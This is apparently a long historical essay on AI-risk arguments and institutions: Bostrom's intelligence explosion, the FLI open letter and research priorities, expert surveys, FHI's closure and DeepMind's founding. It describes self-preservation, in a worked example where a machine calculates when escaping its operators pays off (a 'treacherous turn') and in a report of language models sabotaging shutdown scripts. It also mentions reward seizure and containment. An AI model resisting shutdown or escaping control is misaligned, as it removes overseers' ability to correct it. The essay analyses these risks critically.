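Once the machine does much of the work of improving itself, the effort grows along with its intelligence, so Good's intelligence explosion follows unless further improvement gets harder just as fast. Bostrom thought the transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it could take anywhere from minutes to decades, but he expected it to be fast if it happened at all. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish a week-long transition long before the rival began, but in a ten-year transition the two would stay close throughout, and neither could simply impose its will. So far, progress has looked more like the slower case, with several companies staying fairly close to one another for years.

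### One example, with numbers

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, which it does by turning the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The reasoning is clearer in a smaller example, in which a machine scores 1 if it proves a theorem and 0 if it doesn't, and nothing else affects its score. On the laboratory's computers, it has a 60 per cent chance of success if nobody turns it off. There is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will turn it off before it finishes, so its expected score if it stays there is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

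It could also try to copy itself onto thousands of other computers, where it would have a 90 per cent chance of finding the proof and nobody could turn it off. If the staff catch it trying, they shut it down and it scores 0.

| Chance of escaping | Expected score if it stays | Expected score if it tries to escape | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.48 | 0.27 | Stay |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.45 | Stay |
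| 60% | 0.48 | 0.54 | Escape |
| 95% | 0.48 | 0.86 | Escape |

The machine has the same goal in every row and no malice towards anyone. It behaves well while it is weak, but the staff cannot tell from this what it will do once its chance of escaping passes about 53 per cent. Bostrom called such a change in behaviour a "treacherous turn".

The designers could subtract points for escaping, but then they would have to anticipate every other harmful plan too, much as Weld and Etzioni's users had to list every harm. Armstrong studied a different approach, in which the machine gets the same score whether or not someone turns it off. In Tallinn's words, it would have to "assign equal value" to a world with it and a world without it. This is hard to arrange without also making the machine indifferent to everything else that depends on its staying on.

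### What this says about real systems

The argument applies to a machine that compares plans by a fixed score, looks well ahead, and knows enough about the world to include its own operators in its plans. A chess program does only the first two. In a 2018 blog post, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, the Utrecht research group Responsible Intelligent Systems objected that a program's goal has no meaning outside the set of possibilities its designers defined. This is right about chess programs, which choose only among legal moves and so cannot disable a power switch. Omohundro's claim that the drives would appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" was too strong. But the objection is much weaker now that companies let language models write programs and send email, because nobody has listed everything such a system might do.

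There is now some evidence from real models. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was going to shut down. Some of OpenAI's models interfered with the shutdown script and carried on, in a few cases after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Omohundro predicted such behaviour, but it could also be a habit from training that rewards finishing the task. Either way, people would want to fix it before such a model controlled anything important.

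The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than it sounds. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that any given goal would be easy to build in. The thesis refutes the view, which Yudkowsky once held, that a clever machine is bound to be kind, but it gives no reason to expect that the machines people build will be unkind. That depends on how developers train them, which the philosophy barely addresses.

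Some philosophers think the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. In the second step it means skill at finding means to an end. By the fourth, the machine can understand and outmanoeuvre all of humanity, and we might expect a mind that capable to consider whether its goal was worth having. Bostrom replies in his paper with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can plan brilliantly, and his planning is what affects other people. The reply is persuasive that such minds are possible, but it leaves open how common they would be.

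Eric Drexler, who also worked at FHI, disputed the assumption that superintelligence would be a single agent. In 2019 he argued that companies would more naturally build many separate AI services, each for a limited task, and could get most of the benefits that way. Sandberg thinks Drexler's argument anticipated much about language models. It resembles Holden Karnofsky's case for tool AI and has the same weakness.

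Other critics objected more to the book's priorities than to its logic. Terah Lyons, who ran the industry group Partnership on AI, told Popular Science that neglecting present problems such as biased algorithms risked "building a world that we don't want to live in". She added that some of these problems were early versions of those superintelligence might cause, which is a good reason to work on both.

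### Asking the experts

To find out what AI researchers expected, Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organised many of FHI's AI conferences, asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The dates below are the median years by which respondents saw a 50 per cent chance of this.

| Group | Asked | Replied | Response rate | Median date |
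|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

On average, the respondents gave an 18 per cent chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad", a category that included extinction. This figure is the average of their estimates, not the share of respondents who expected such an outcome.

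Attendees of a conference on AGI, who presumably already took the subject seriously, supplied 42 per cent of the replies. They gave the earliest median date and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 24 per cent, against 8 per cent among the most-cited authors. Most of those authors didn't reply, and the ones who did may have been unusually interested in the question. The survey is therefore decent evidence that some prominent researchers were worried, but it doesn't reliably show how common that worry was.

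Oren Etzioni, who had called for safe softbots in 1994, ran a poll in 2016 to show that experts were not worried. He asked the fellows of AAAI when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, about two-thirds said in more than 25 years and a quarter said never. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not require a breakthrough soon. Etzioni's results also conflict less than he suggested with the survey he was criticising. He asked about superintelligence, and "more than 25 years" meant after 2041, which is later than that survey's median date for human-level machines.

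Katja Grace and colleagues have since run much larger surveys, which began at FHI. In late 2023 they received responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's forecast. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put it at 10 per cent or more.

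Wording matters even more for the dates. When respondents to the same survey were asked about machines taking over every occupation, instead of every task, the answer was 2116, which is 69 years later. Researchers who had thought hard about the question would not give answers so far apart, so neither date is a reliable basis for planning. The figures on extinction are more useful, because they show that a substantial minority of the people building AI think it could be catastrophic. In 2009, the AAAI panel had given the public the opposite impression.

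### Readers, money and the end of FHI

*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller. Elon Musk recommended it within weeks of publication and Bill Gates did so the next year. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015.

The book had a large effect on FHI's finances. Up to 2016, the Martin School, the insurance company Amlin and private donors had given the institute a little over £4 million. Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg dates the rise in funding to the book's success, though Karnofsky had long been interested in the subject and might have funded FHI anyway. The institute grew to about 40 staff. It is much harder to show that the book changed anyone's career, because most people who joined FHI afterwards could also have met the ideas on LessWrong or through effective altruism, a movement that seeks the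 most effective ways of doing good.

Oxford gave the subject credibility, but it also controlled who FHI could hire. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by the Faculty of Philosophy and says it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Sandberg admits that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics and misjudged how their messages would come across. The faculty might well give a different account.

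Many of FHI's researchers left. The AI governance team, by then the institute's largest, had left the university in 2021 and become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

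## The public warnings of 2014 and the open letter of January 2015

A few months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, four well-known scientists complained in a newspaper that hardly anyone was studying the dangers of AI. By the end of the year Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had made much more dramatic statements, and several AI researchers had told the public not to worry. In January 2015 people from both sides signed the same open letter.

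### Predictions and requests

The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published the first of these warnings in *The Independent* on 1 May 2014. Prompted by *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind lives on in a computer, they wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake in history". The newspaper's headline began with Hawking's name, and readers have tended to treat the article as his.

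The four predicted that the creation of AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They reasoned that no law of physics prevents people from arranging particles to compute better than a brain does. They relied on I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge's Singularity to describe what might happen next. The effects of AI, they wrote, depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

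Their request was much vaguer. If aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, nobody would reply, "OK, call us when you get here", yet the four thought people were treating AI in roughly that way. They found "little serious research" outside four nonprofits, which were the Cambridge and Oxford centres, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the new Future of Life Institute. They ended by saying that everyone should ask what they could do now. Moss (2014), announcing the article for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, described it as "a call for more research", which is fair, although it did not specify any. At least a reader who agreed knew which organisations to contact. (Three of the four authors advised the Cambridge centre, and Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The biographical notes under the article mentioned neither fact.)

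Musk's statements began on 17 June, in an interview with the business channel CNBC. He had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk: I'm Afraid of a 'Terminator'-Like Catastrophe*, quoted him as saying that he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on", not to make a profit. Musk brought up the *Terminator* films and said that people "should try to make sure the outcomes are good, not bad" (reprinted in Fortune, 2017). When an interviewer asked which of these dangers he could do something about, he said he didn't know.

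In August, Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. At an MIT symposium on 24 October, an audience member asked him about AI. He guessed that it was "our biggest existential threat" and compared developers to a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. CSER, whose advisory board Musk had joined several months earlier, reported that he was also "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level.

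On 2 December, a BBC reporter asked Hawking about his new communication system, which learned from his writing and suggested the next word. Hawking responded with a warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself faster and faster, and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the conversation program Cleverbot. Carpenter said nobody could know whether a superior machine would help people, ignore them or destroy them, but he expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time".

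| Date in 2014 | Speaker | Danger predicted | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek | AI might be the last great event in human history | More research, in general terms |
| 17 June | Musk | "Scary outcomes" | Make sure the outcomes are good |
| August | Musk | "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" | Be careful, and read Bostrom |
| 24 October | Musk | "Our biggest existential threat" | Perhaps some regulation |
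| 2 December | Hawking | The end of the human race | None reported |

Only the first of the five statements was a call for research. The later ones were shorter, more frightening, and got a lot of attention, but they included no specific problems for computer scientists to work on. Musk's one definite request was for regulation, so it is a little surprising that he funded research three months later.

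### "Relax. Chill."

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, was running Rethink Robotics in 2014. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published that year on Robohub, he complained about famous people "who are in tech but not AI" speculating about malevolent machines. He thought it was a mistake to worry about such machines "anytime in the next few hundred years".

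Brooks argued that the public had mistaken progress in one part of intelligence for progress in all of it. A deep learning system could tell whether a picture showed a cat, but it did not know what a cat is and had no goals of its own. A Roomba does not know that people exist and treats a person in its path like any other obstacle. A malevolent machine would need intentions, a deep understanding of people to outwit them, and hands or other tools better than theirs. Brooks considered each of these harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after more than a century of powered flight. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, researchers might build a machine with the intentions of a lizard in the next 30 years.

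Brooks cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions to show that nobody could tell when human-level AI would arrive. They had found that experts predicted no differently from amateurs, and that people in every decade tended to put it 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". But if nobody knows, his own guess that it was centuries away deserves no more trust than the others. He also wrote that nobody was really trying to connect a system with broad knowledge of the world to a robot, which is roughly what AutoRT did ten years later.

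Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, thought fear of AI distracted people from a political problem. In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk Edge published with replies from other researchers, he imagined cheap printed drones that fly around killing people, sent by teenagers or terrorists in one version and by an AI in the other. Lanier argued that it makes no difference who sends them, because the harm comes from the drones, and society has to find a way to stop such things from spreading whether or not AI ever exists. This argument works well for drones but less well for a machine that could reach thousands of different tools through the internet, since nobody could restrict all those tools in advance.

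Oren Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, joined the sceptics in December. In an essay for the online magazine Backchannel, he argued that people confuse intelligence with autonomy, and that a cleverer program will not start choosing its own goals. A forum post, *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, summarised his view as "AGI won't happen, at least not any time soon" and noted that he had co-written a well-read paper on AI safety 20 years before. In that paper's example, a softbot with no goals of its own deleted a user's files because the user had asked for more disk space. Etzioni's argument was a good reply to fears of a machine like the one in *The Terminator*, but a poor reply to his own example, in which the harm came from carrying out a user's request.

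Andrew Ng, a former member of the AAAI panel who led research at the Chinese company Baidu, objected to the warnings early in 2015, saying that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Russell later answered that people were in effect planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what it would breathe on arrival.

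### Russell's reply

Russell was harder to dismiss than Musk or Hawking, because a large share of the world's AI students had learned the subject from his textbook. He spent much of 2012 to 2014 in Paris. *AI and Uncertainty* describes him riding the Metro to choir practice one winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when he decided that AI should help people have moments like that one. Designers would have to build systems that work out with people what they want, instead of giving a machine an objective and leaving it to act alone. This is Russell's recollection of a feeling, and he had already been thinking about the dangers for some time, but it explains why his contributions soon differed from the other warnings, since he now had something he wanted his colleagues to build.

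Russell set out the problem in November 2014 in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a comment on Lanier's talk. The physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell wrote that the time between an expert calling something impossible and its discovery may sometimes be hours rather than the centuries Brooks suggested. He granted that many arguments for worrying were bad, especially those about computers spontaneously becoming conscious and evil, but he thought the sceptics were answering those and ignoring the better ones by Omohundro and Bostrom.

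His own version needed no evil machine. AI researchers try to build systems that make good decisions, where "good" means that the outcome scores highly on some objective that a person has specified. If the objective depends on only some of the things the system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose, for example, that a machine divides 100 units of electricity between a factory, which gets f, and a hospital, which gets h, and that its objective counts only what the factory gets:

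maximise f, where f + h = 100

The best solution is f = 100 and h = 0. The machine cuts off the hospital's power because the factory could use it and the objective doesn't include the hospital. If the hospital had its own generator that the machine couldn't access, it would be safe, so the argument gets stronger as machines gain access to more of the world. Russell compared the result to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which people get exactly what they ask for.

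Russell also wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and he considered such regulation infeasible and misdirected. He wanted to change the field's goal from intelligence alone to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". Nuclear fusion researchers treat containment as part of their subject, and he wanted AI researchers to treat alignment with human values the same way. A sceptic about superintelligence could accept much of this, because even a fairly unintelligent household robot needs information about its owner's values.

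### Three days in Puerto Rico

Tegmark had founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard statistics doctoral student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark of Boston University. Tallinn had co-founded Skype and helped to start the Cambridge centre. The institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn and the two organisations paid for it.

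The Future of Life Institute put several of the people it needed to persuade on the organising committee. The 11 members included all three founders of DeepMind, Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig of Google, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel. About 70 researchers came, including economists, lawyers and philosophers. The organisers invited no reporters and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Brooks and others blamed the press for the alarm, so this privacy probably made it easier for AI researchers to attend.

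Many of the people most worried about superintelligence attended. Bostrom spoke, and at least four of MIRI's staff were there, whereas the AAAI panel had included nobody from that institute. The first day dealt mainly with jobs and the economy, and the last morning with law. On the second morning, researchers from DeepMind, Vicarious and Carnegie Mellon University discussed how and when people might build human-level AI, and the organisers asked them in the programme to leave the machines' goals and ethics for later. The panel "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" began at four that afternoon, after more than two hours of "free play/breakout sessions on the beach". Vinge and Yudkowsky sat on it with Shane Legg of DeepMind, who seems to have argued with Yudkowsky online about Friendly AI years before.

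Musk spoke in the same session. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015) treated it as remarkable that someone so famous would address a conference on AI ethics, a subject that had long belonged to "obscure academics". According to an article republished by Pressenza, most of the AI researchers present guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, though some expected it to take centuries. Neither the attendees, who had traveled to an island to discuss AI safety, nor the AAAI panel was a random sample.

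### A letter that sceptics could sign

The institute announced its open letter on 11 January, in a post by Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter is four paragraphs long, and part of it repeats the newspaper article of the previous May almost word for word. Both texts say that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence" and that nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies that intelligence. Russell and Tegmark worked on both, so the shared passage almost certainly came from the article.

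The letter's changes to the May article are more interesting than the wording it copied. The article put the eradication of "war, disease, and poverty" high on everyone's list. The letter omits war and calls the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". Where the article warned that creating AI might be the last event in human history, the letter mentions "potential pitfalls", and it never refers to superintelligence or extinction. It calls for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", with the aim that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

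Almost nobody could object to the letter's call for research. Researchers who expected superintelligence within decades could sign because the research might prevent a catastrophe, but so could those who thought it was 500 years away and only wanted self-driving cars to be safe. Bloomberg reported the following month that Tegmark had circulated the letter to find such common ground. Etzioni said he signed because he thought the field was being "impugned" by one-sided coverage of its risks. Yudkowsky, who thought AI might kill everyone, also signed.

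The Future of Life Institute reprinted the early signatures in *AI Magazine* in the order they came in. The list begins with Russell, Tom Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman, followed soon after by DeepMind's founders and three leading figures in deep learning, Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Musk and Hawking appear much further down. Nearly everyone still living who had made one of the earlier calls is also listed, including Vinge, Weld, Etzioni, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bill Joy is not on the list, but he had asked for something quite different.

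News reports dropped the letter's careful wording. The BBC's headline was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", but no one had made that pledge. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked such coverage and interviewed Krakovna and Selman, who had both worked with the institute. Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence. Selman said that one purpose of the letter was to calm the public. An AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", he said, and defining the problem was a job for "a few people". He was more concerned that a mortgage company's software might break privacy law while pursuing the goal its owners had set.

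A few days later the magazine had to add an update. Musk had given the institute $10 million, and said in a video that some of the possible outcomes were so severe that human civilisation might not recover. The article's author admitted to having underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. But Selman and Musk had both described the letter accurately, as each of them understood it. Its vagueness brought them together, and for the same reason the signatures cannot show how many AI researchers feared a loss of control. (Selman also doubted in that interview that computers would become great programmers or great mathematicians, and thought the barriers might be fundamental. They have since become both.)

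### What the researchers were to work on

The letter came with a list of research problems, so it offered more than general statements that were easy to agree with. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the list for the Future of Life Institute, with a lot of help from János Krámár and Richard Mallah on the first version. *AI Magazine* published a revised version at the end of 2015.

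"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document accompanying the letter, began with subjects that had little to do with superintelligence. Economists could forecast which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and study what helps people without work to live well. Lawyers could work out who is liable when a self-driving car causes harm. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, the manufacturers "might get not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". Other questions concerned privacy and whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them. The AAAI panel had listed several of these subjects in 2009.

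"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divided safety into four problems for computer scientists and discussed each twice, once for existing systems and once for machines that might surpass people.

| Problem | In plain words | Near-term example | Long-term example | Earlier work cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a car's software obeys its rules | Proving things about a machine that rewrites itself | Good, Vinge, MIRI |
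| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A vacuum cleaner with a badly chosen goal | Teaching a machine what people value | Wallach and Allen, Bostrom, MIRI |
| Security | Can outsiders tamper with it? | Resisting cyberattacks | Containing a machine that may be dangerous | Yampolskiy, Bostrom |
| Control | I built it wrong; can I fix it? | Handing the wheel back to a driver | A machine that does not resist being switched off | Omohundro, Bostrom, MIRI |

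Verification and validity are easy to confuse. A proof that a system is safe always has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ", where φ stands for the designers' assumptions and ψ for their requirements. Even if the proof is flawless, the assumptions may be false or the requirements inadequate. Weld and Etzioni's softbot could illustrate both problems. Its designers might prove that if copying to tape always works (φ), every file will always be on tape or on the disk (ψ). If the tape is faulty, φ is false and the user loses the file. If the softbot empties a file without deleting it, φ and ψ both hold, but the user still loses the contents.

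Russell and his co-authors illustrated the second kind of failure with a robot vacuum cleaner. If its goal is to pick up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up over and over. The robot can defeat its owner's purpose in this way without any of the abilities that Brooks had listed, and without any concept of people. Designers can correct it by rewarding a clean floor instead of collected dirt. But they cannot in general prove that they have chosen the right requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

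### The longer term

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compared research on future machines to home insurance. People insure their houses even though a fire is very unlikely, and by the same reasoning a "nonnegligible" chance of human-level AI is enough to justify a modest amount of research. Good had argued for his association in nearly the same way in 1970. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of research, since an insurer pays if the house burns, while a research project may fail. As evidence that the chance was not negligible, the paper cited Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy as "moonshine" and an Astronomer Royal's description of space travel in 1956 as "utter bilge". These examples show that experts can be too pessimistic, but Herbert Simon's 20-year forecast was too optimistic, so the record is a reason for uncertainty rather than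 for expecting AI soon.

The long-term part of the validity problem was close to the problem Yudkowsky had worked on. The authors doubted that anyone could write down human preferences in full. Even the law would be a poor substitute, because lawmakers assume that people who already share ordinary values will interpret it case by case. Rewarding a machine for good behaviour could also fail, because a capable enough machine might seize control of the reward. They suggested inverse reinforcement learning, Russell's 1998 idea that a machine could infer what people want by watching what they do. Russell and Andrew Ng developed the idea in a 2000 paper.

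On security, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" considered confining a dangerous machine, which Vinge had thought hopeless. It acknowledged that a container able to hold any possible AI might be too difficult to build, and suggested designing a machine and its container together so that the builders could account for the weaknesses of both.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" took the control problem from Omohundro, citing a talk he gave at the Singularity Institute's 2007 Summit. It proposed experiments on simple systems that resist being switched off or gather resources, to find out when a machine would really do so. It also proposed giving machines goals of limited scope, and studying machines that care much less about the distant future than the near one, because such machines would gain less from stockpiling resources.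 A sceptic might have used the same experiments to show that the worry was exaggerated.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence," the paper released with the open letter, quotes the AAAI panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research. An ellipsis replaces the panel's doubts about a large-scale loss of control, so a reader would not guess that the panel's main message had been reassurance.

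"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cites six of the eight earlier calls or groups of calls. It mentions Good's 1965 paper and Vinge's essay together, once, as sources for the idea of machines that improve themselves, but leaves out Good's proposal for an association. Weld and Etzioni are cited for the line about society rejecting unsafe agents, and Bostrom and the AAAI panel are each cited several times. MIRI has the most works on the list, with six technical reports and two other papers by its researchers, nearly all from 2014. None of Yudkowsky's essays is cited. MIRI had finished its agenda only weeks before the conference, and academic authors would have found it much harder to cite if it had still been explaining itself mainly through blog posts.

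"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cites neither Joy nor Wiener. Joy had wanted scientists to stop, so his argument was no help in drawing up a list of things to study. Wiener, however, had described the validity problem in 1960, and his absence is further evidence that Russell did not get the problem from him.

### Signatures and grants

The letter had more than 150 signatures when the institute released it, nearly 7,000 when *AI Magazine* went to press and over 8,000 by February 2016. Anyone could sign, and the signatories included artists, film-makers and students, so the totals are a poor measure of opinion among AI researchers. The first hundred or so names did far more to make the subject respectable than the later ones.

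Musk's $10 million let the institute ask for proposals almost immediately, and it announced the results on 1 July 2015. The 37 successful teams, about one in eight of those that applied, received an average of roughly $190,000. According to the institute's announcement, researchers at Berkeley and Oxford would study how AI systems could learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on systems that explain their decisions, which the AAAI panel had also asked for. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI would study how to keep superintelligent systems in line with human interests, and Heather Roff, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, would examine how people can keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons. The grant recipients, like the letter's signatories, had quite different ideas of what the danger was.

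In March 2023 the same institute published another open letter, this time calling for an immediate pause in the most advanced AI research rather than more work on safety. Bloomberg Businessweek (2023) pointed out that nobody had written in 2015 about the risk that self-interested technology companies would come to dominate the field. Aguirre, who had been in Puerto Rico and helped to draft the second letter, said that at the time there weren't "giant companies competing with one another". The first letter had, however, described a "virtuous cycle" that would start this competition. Once small improvements in AI became worth large sums of money, investors would pay for more research, which would bring further improvements. By 2023 the institute was describing this cycle as "an out-of-control race".

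## DeepMind and OpenAI: companies whose founders took up the warnings

Three of the companies now leading AI development had founders who took the early warnings seriously. Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in Britain in 2010. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers started OpenAI in December 2015, and some of OpenAI's staff left during the Covid pandemic to start Anthropic. All three companies set out to build the kind of machine the warnings were about, so people who called for safety may have helped start the race they feared. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by helping DeepMind get funding and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

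### Why Legg wanted to build it

In his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence*, Legg (2008) analysed AIXI, a theoretical agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised AIXI by combining a theory of prediction with decision theory, according to the university's notice of the thesis defence (USI, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008).

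Legg and Hutter used similar mathematics to define intelligence:

intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the reward an agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. If an agent expects a reward of 0.8 in an environment where K is 1 and 0.4 in one where K is 3, the two environments add 0.40 and 0.05 to its score. The score does not depend on whether the reward is good for anyone, so a machine could score extremely well and still be a disaster for people.

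*Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Legg's view that superintelligent AI would be "something approaching absolute power". Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had awarded him a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars. In a 2011 interview, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. He said the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that nobody had a good estimate.

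Legg wanted to build such a machine anyway because he thought nobody could make it safe without "a concrete and grounded understanding of AGI", an argument he seems to have made to Yudkowsky earlier. One reader objected that people can study a range of designs and check which are safe before building any. Legg's position has held up better than this objection, for the same reason that Karnofsky's preference for experiments has. But it also gives anyone who worries about AI a reason to speed up its development.

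Legg also thought that awareness of the danger was too low, and that raising it might backfire. He said that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and begin an arms race.

### Money from people who were worried

Through people connected to the Singularity Institute's Singularity Summit, DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who was then the institute's most important donor and became an investor in DeepMind. This part of Altman's claim about Yudkowsky is fairly well supported. Legg did not need the institute to interest him in AGI, because he had already been working on the theory of general intelligence for years.

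Jaan Tallinn invested later and for a different reason. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He had been a sceptic until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. He joined DeepMind's board, and his fund bought shares in its second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

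Whether such an investment displaces other money depends on how much other investors would have supplied. Suppose a company wants to raise $10 million and Tallinn offers $2 million. If investors who don't care about safety would have supplied the full amount, his money just replaces $2 million of theirs. If they would have supplied only $7 million, his money is additional and the company can hire more researchers. The second case was more likely in DeepMind's early years, when few investors took AGI seriously. Tallinn's stake was about 1 per cent, so he can't have made much difference either way as an investor, though he may have had more influence as a director.

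### The ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $400 million, and the founders made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale. Sebastian Mallaby describes what happened next in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of the book, Suleyman pressed Google hardest for a board to oversee ethics and safety but lacked the political skills to get it.

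Hassabis then spent more than two years negotiating for DeepMind to become partly independent inside Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Times of India's *When Sundar Pichai made it clear to Demis Hassabis* describes a proposed oversight board of three groups of three, and a $1 billion plan to leave if the talks failed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, ended the talks because AI was too central to Google's main business.

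DeepMind's founders were in the strongest position before the sale, when they could still refuse it, but they obtained only a promise of a board whose powers would be negotiated later. Pichai's reason also suggests that their success weakened their position. Google might have accepted an outside board with real authority over an experimental laboratory, but by the time of those negotiations AI mattered to the whole company.

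The founders had also sold DeepMind to Google on the understanding that Google would keep DeepMind's technology out of weapons. Alex Turner, a researcher who has since resigned, says Google later agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. Hassabis now wants an American standards body to oversee the leading AI companies.

Mallaby's book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so it may present his motives favorably. But a reviewer in The Wire describes a series of failed attempts at governance as a main theme of the book, so its account of his results is not especially flattering.

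### From a warning to a plan

In early 2015 Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), which invests in startups. His blog post *Technology predictions* listed confident statements that had proved wrong, including the remarks about "moonshine" and "utter bilge" that Russell, Tegmark and Dewey also quoted in their research priorities. In two longer posts he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

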